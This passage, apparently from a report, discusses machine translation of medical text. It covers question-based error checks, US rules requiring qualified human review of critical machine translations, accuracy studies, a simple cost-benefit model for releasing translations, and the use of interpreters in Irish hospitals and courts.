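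A user who reads a back-translation must still spot the difference between two similar sentences. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) breaks the comparison into questions. For "Take one tablet twice a day with food", the questions might be how often to take the tablet and what to take with it. Software answers each question from the source and again from the back-translation, and a mismatch suggests an error. This draws attention to the facts that matter, but it misses any error that the back-translation hides.

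*Should I Share this Translation?* (2025) tested several ways to help people decide whether to share a translation they couldn't read. Participants decided first without help, then with highlighted errors, a language model's explanation, a back-translation or a table of questions and answers. Everything except the highlights significantly improved their decisions, and the question tables worked best. The highlights probably fell short because someone who can't read the language can see that a word may be wrong but not whether the error matters.

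### When the law requires human review

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in certain health programmes, including those that receive federal funding. The regulation on language access, reproduced in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, requires a qualified human translator to review machine translations in any of these situations:

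- The text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Discharge instructions and consent forms would normally meet at least one of these conditions. The requirement applies even when software translates the language well or a detector scores the translation highly. A hospital can use a detector to decide which texts a translator should review first, but not to skip the review.

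For speech, the regulation requires the provider to offer a qualified interpreter when a patient needs interpretation, so a translation app alone would not be enough. In an emergency involving an imminent threat to safety, an unqualified adult may interpret while staff look for a qualified interpreter. The regulation has no matching exception for machine-translated text.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is somewhat more flexible about timing. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, the department called in a letter for human review of critical machine translations "as soon as practicable". This may allow a patient to receive an urgent text before a translator has checked it, but a hospital would be unwise to treat it as a general exemption. The department also said that an employee's own claim to be proficient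 in a language isn't sufficient, which rules out a common workaround for languages with few professional translators.

The human-review requirement was still in force in mid-2026 and appeared in the edition of the regulations dated 20 July. A federal court had struck down only the gender identity parts of the 2024 rule, and LeadingAge's *HHS no longer enforcing prohibition against gender identity discrimination* confirms that the other prohibitions on discrimination remained in force after HHS's notice of 2 June 2026.

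The US health agency's original reasons for requiring people to edit machine translations of critical text are now less convincing for some languages. When it proposed the rule, it said that every study it had reviewed found error rates too high for actual use, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for 'Critical Text'*. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues later found in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate accurately translated at least 90% of the sentences in discharge instructions into Spanish and Chinese, though fewer into Russian. Even at 90%, a sheet of 20 sentences would contain two inaccurate ones on average. Many of those would be harmless, but someone would still have to check for the harmful ones.

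A hospital may struggle to find any qualified translator for a low-resource language. Even unintentional discrimination is unlawful, according to the National Health Law Program (2025), so a hospital probably couldn't defend giving speakers of a rare language much worse service by saying it meant no harm. The regulation requires "reasonable steps" but doesn't specify what a hospital should do if nobody qualified is available in time.

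### When the alternative is no translation

Machine translation should be compared with what patients get without it, because withholding a translation can also hurt people. Adults who don't share a language with their clinicians are more likely to return to hospital. Access to verified interpreters reduces the difference, but professional interpreters are not always available. According to Imperial College London's *AI to improve hospital discharge communication*, almost 700,000 people in north-west London don't speak English as their main language, and patients leaving hospital there often receive important information in English or through informal, unverified translation.

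A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose a good translation does one unit of good compared with no translation, and a catastrophic one does *H* units of harm. If a share *c* of translations are catastrophic, showing them all does more good than harm when

*H* < (1 − *c*) ÷ *c*

If 2% of translations contain a catastrophic error, showing them all does more good than harm unless each catastrophic error does at least 49 times as much harm as a good translation does good. At an error rate of 20%, that threshold falls to 4. If a detector catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of good translations, withholding everything it flags would raise the threshold to 19. Even an imperfect detector could therefore make a weak system worth using for low-risk messages, though not for medicine doses.

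People know when they have no translation, and the calculation leaves out this advantage. A nurse who can't talk to a patient will look for an interpreter, but may not if the software produces a fluent mistranslation. Telling both people that software produced the translation, and asking the patient to repeat instructions back, would reduce this risk, but the software also has to translate what the patient says.

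The case for release is strongest when help is urgent and no interpreter is available. St James's Hospital used interpreters 9,382 times in 2025, mostly in person and for less than an hour. According to Mc Donagh, the hospital wants software for staff who urgently need to make themselves understood and for quick questions about medical history. The case is weaker when software would replace an interpreter who is already available. Ireland's Courts Service, which spends about €4 million a year on translation and interpreting, is considering AI translators to save money (Murphy, 2026, *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money*). In that setting, the software should be compared with a professional interpreter.

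Success in an emergency department wouldn't show that AI translation works for most languages. Emerson (2026) argues in *Lost in translation*, an Irish Times article, that if AI translation can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places. That may be true, but five languages with plenty of training text (Ukrainian, Russian, Romanian, Portuguese and Polish) made up 70% of the interpreting assignments at St James's. Another Dublin hospital needed interpreters for 64 languages over 17 months. Software could do well on the common languages and appear successful overall while failing patients who speak the rest.

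Those patients may also have the fewest alternatives. Hurley O'Dwyer (2025), in *Language Matters*, calls for formal interpreter qualifications in Ireland and support for languages such as Romani. If software handles Polish well, a hospital could move some of its interpreting budget to Romani. For Romani speakers, it could use machine translation for directions and appointment times while it looks for an interpreter to explain the treatment.
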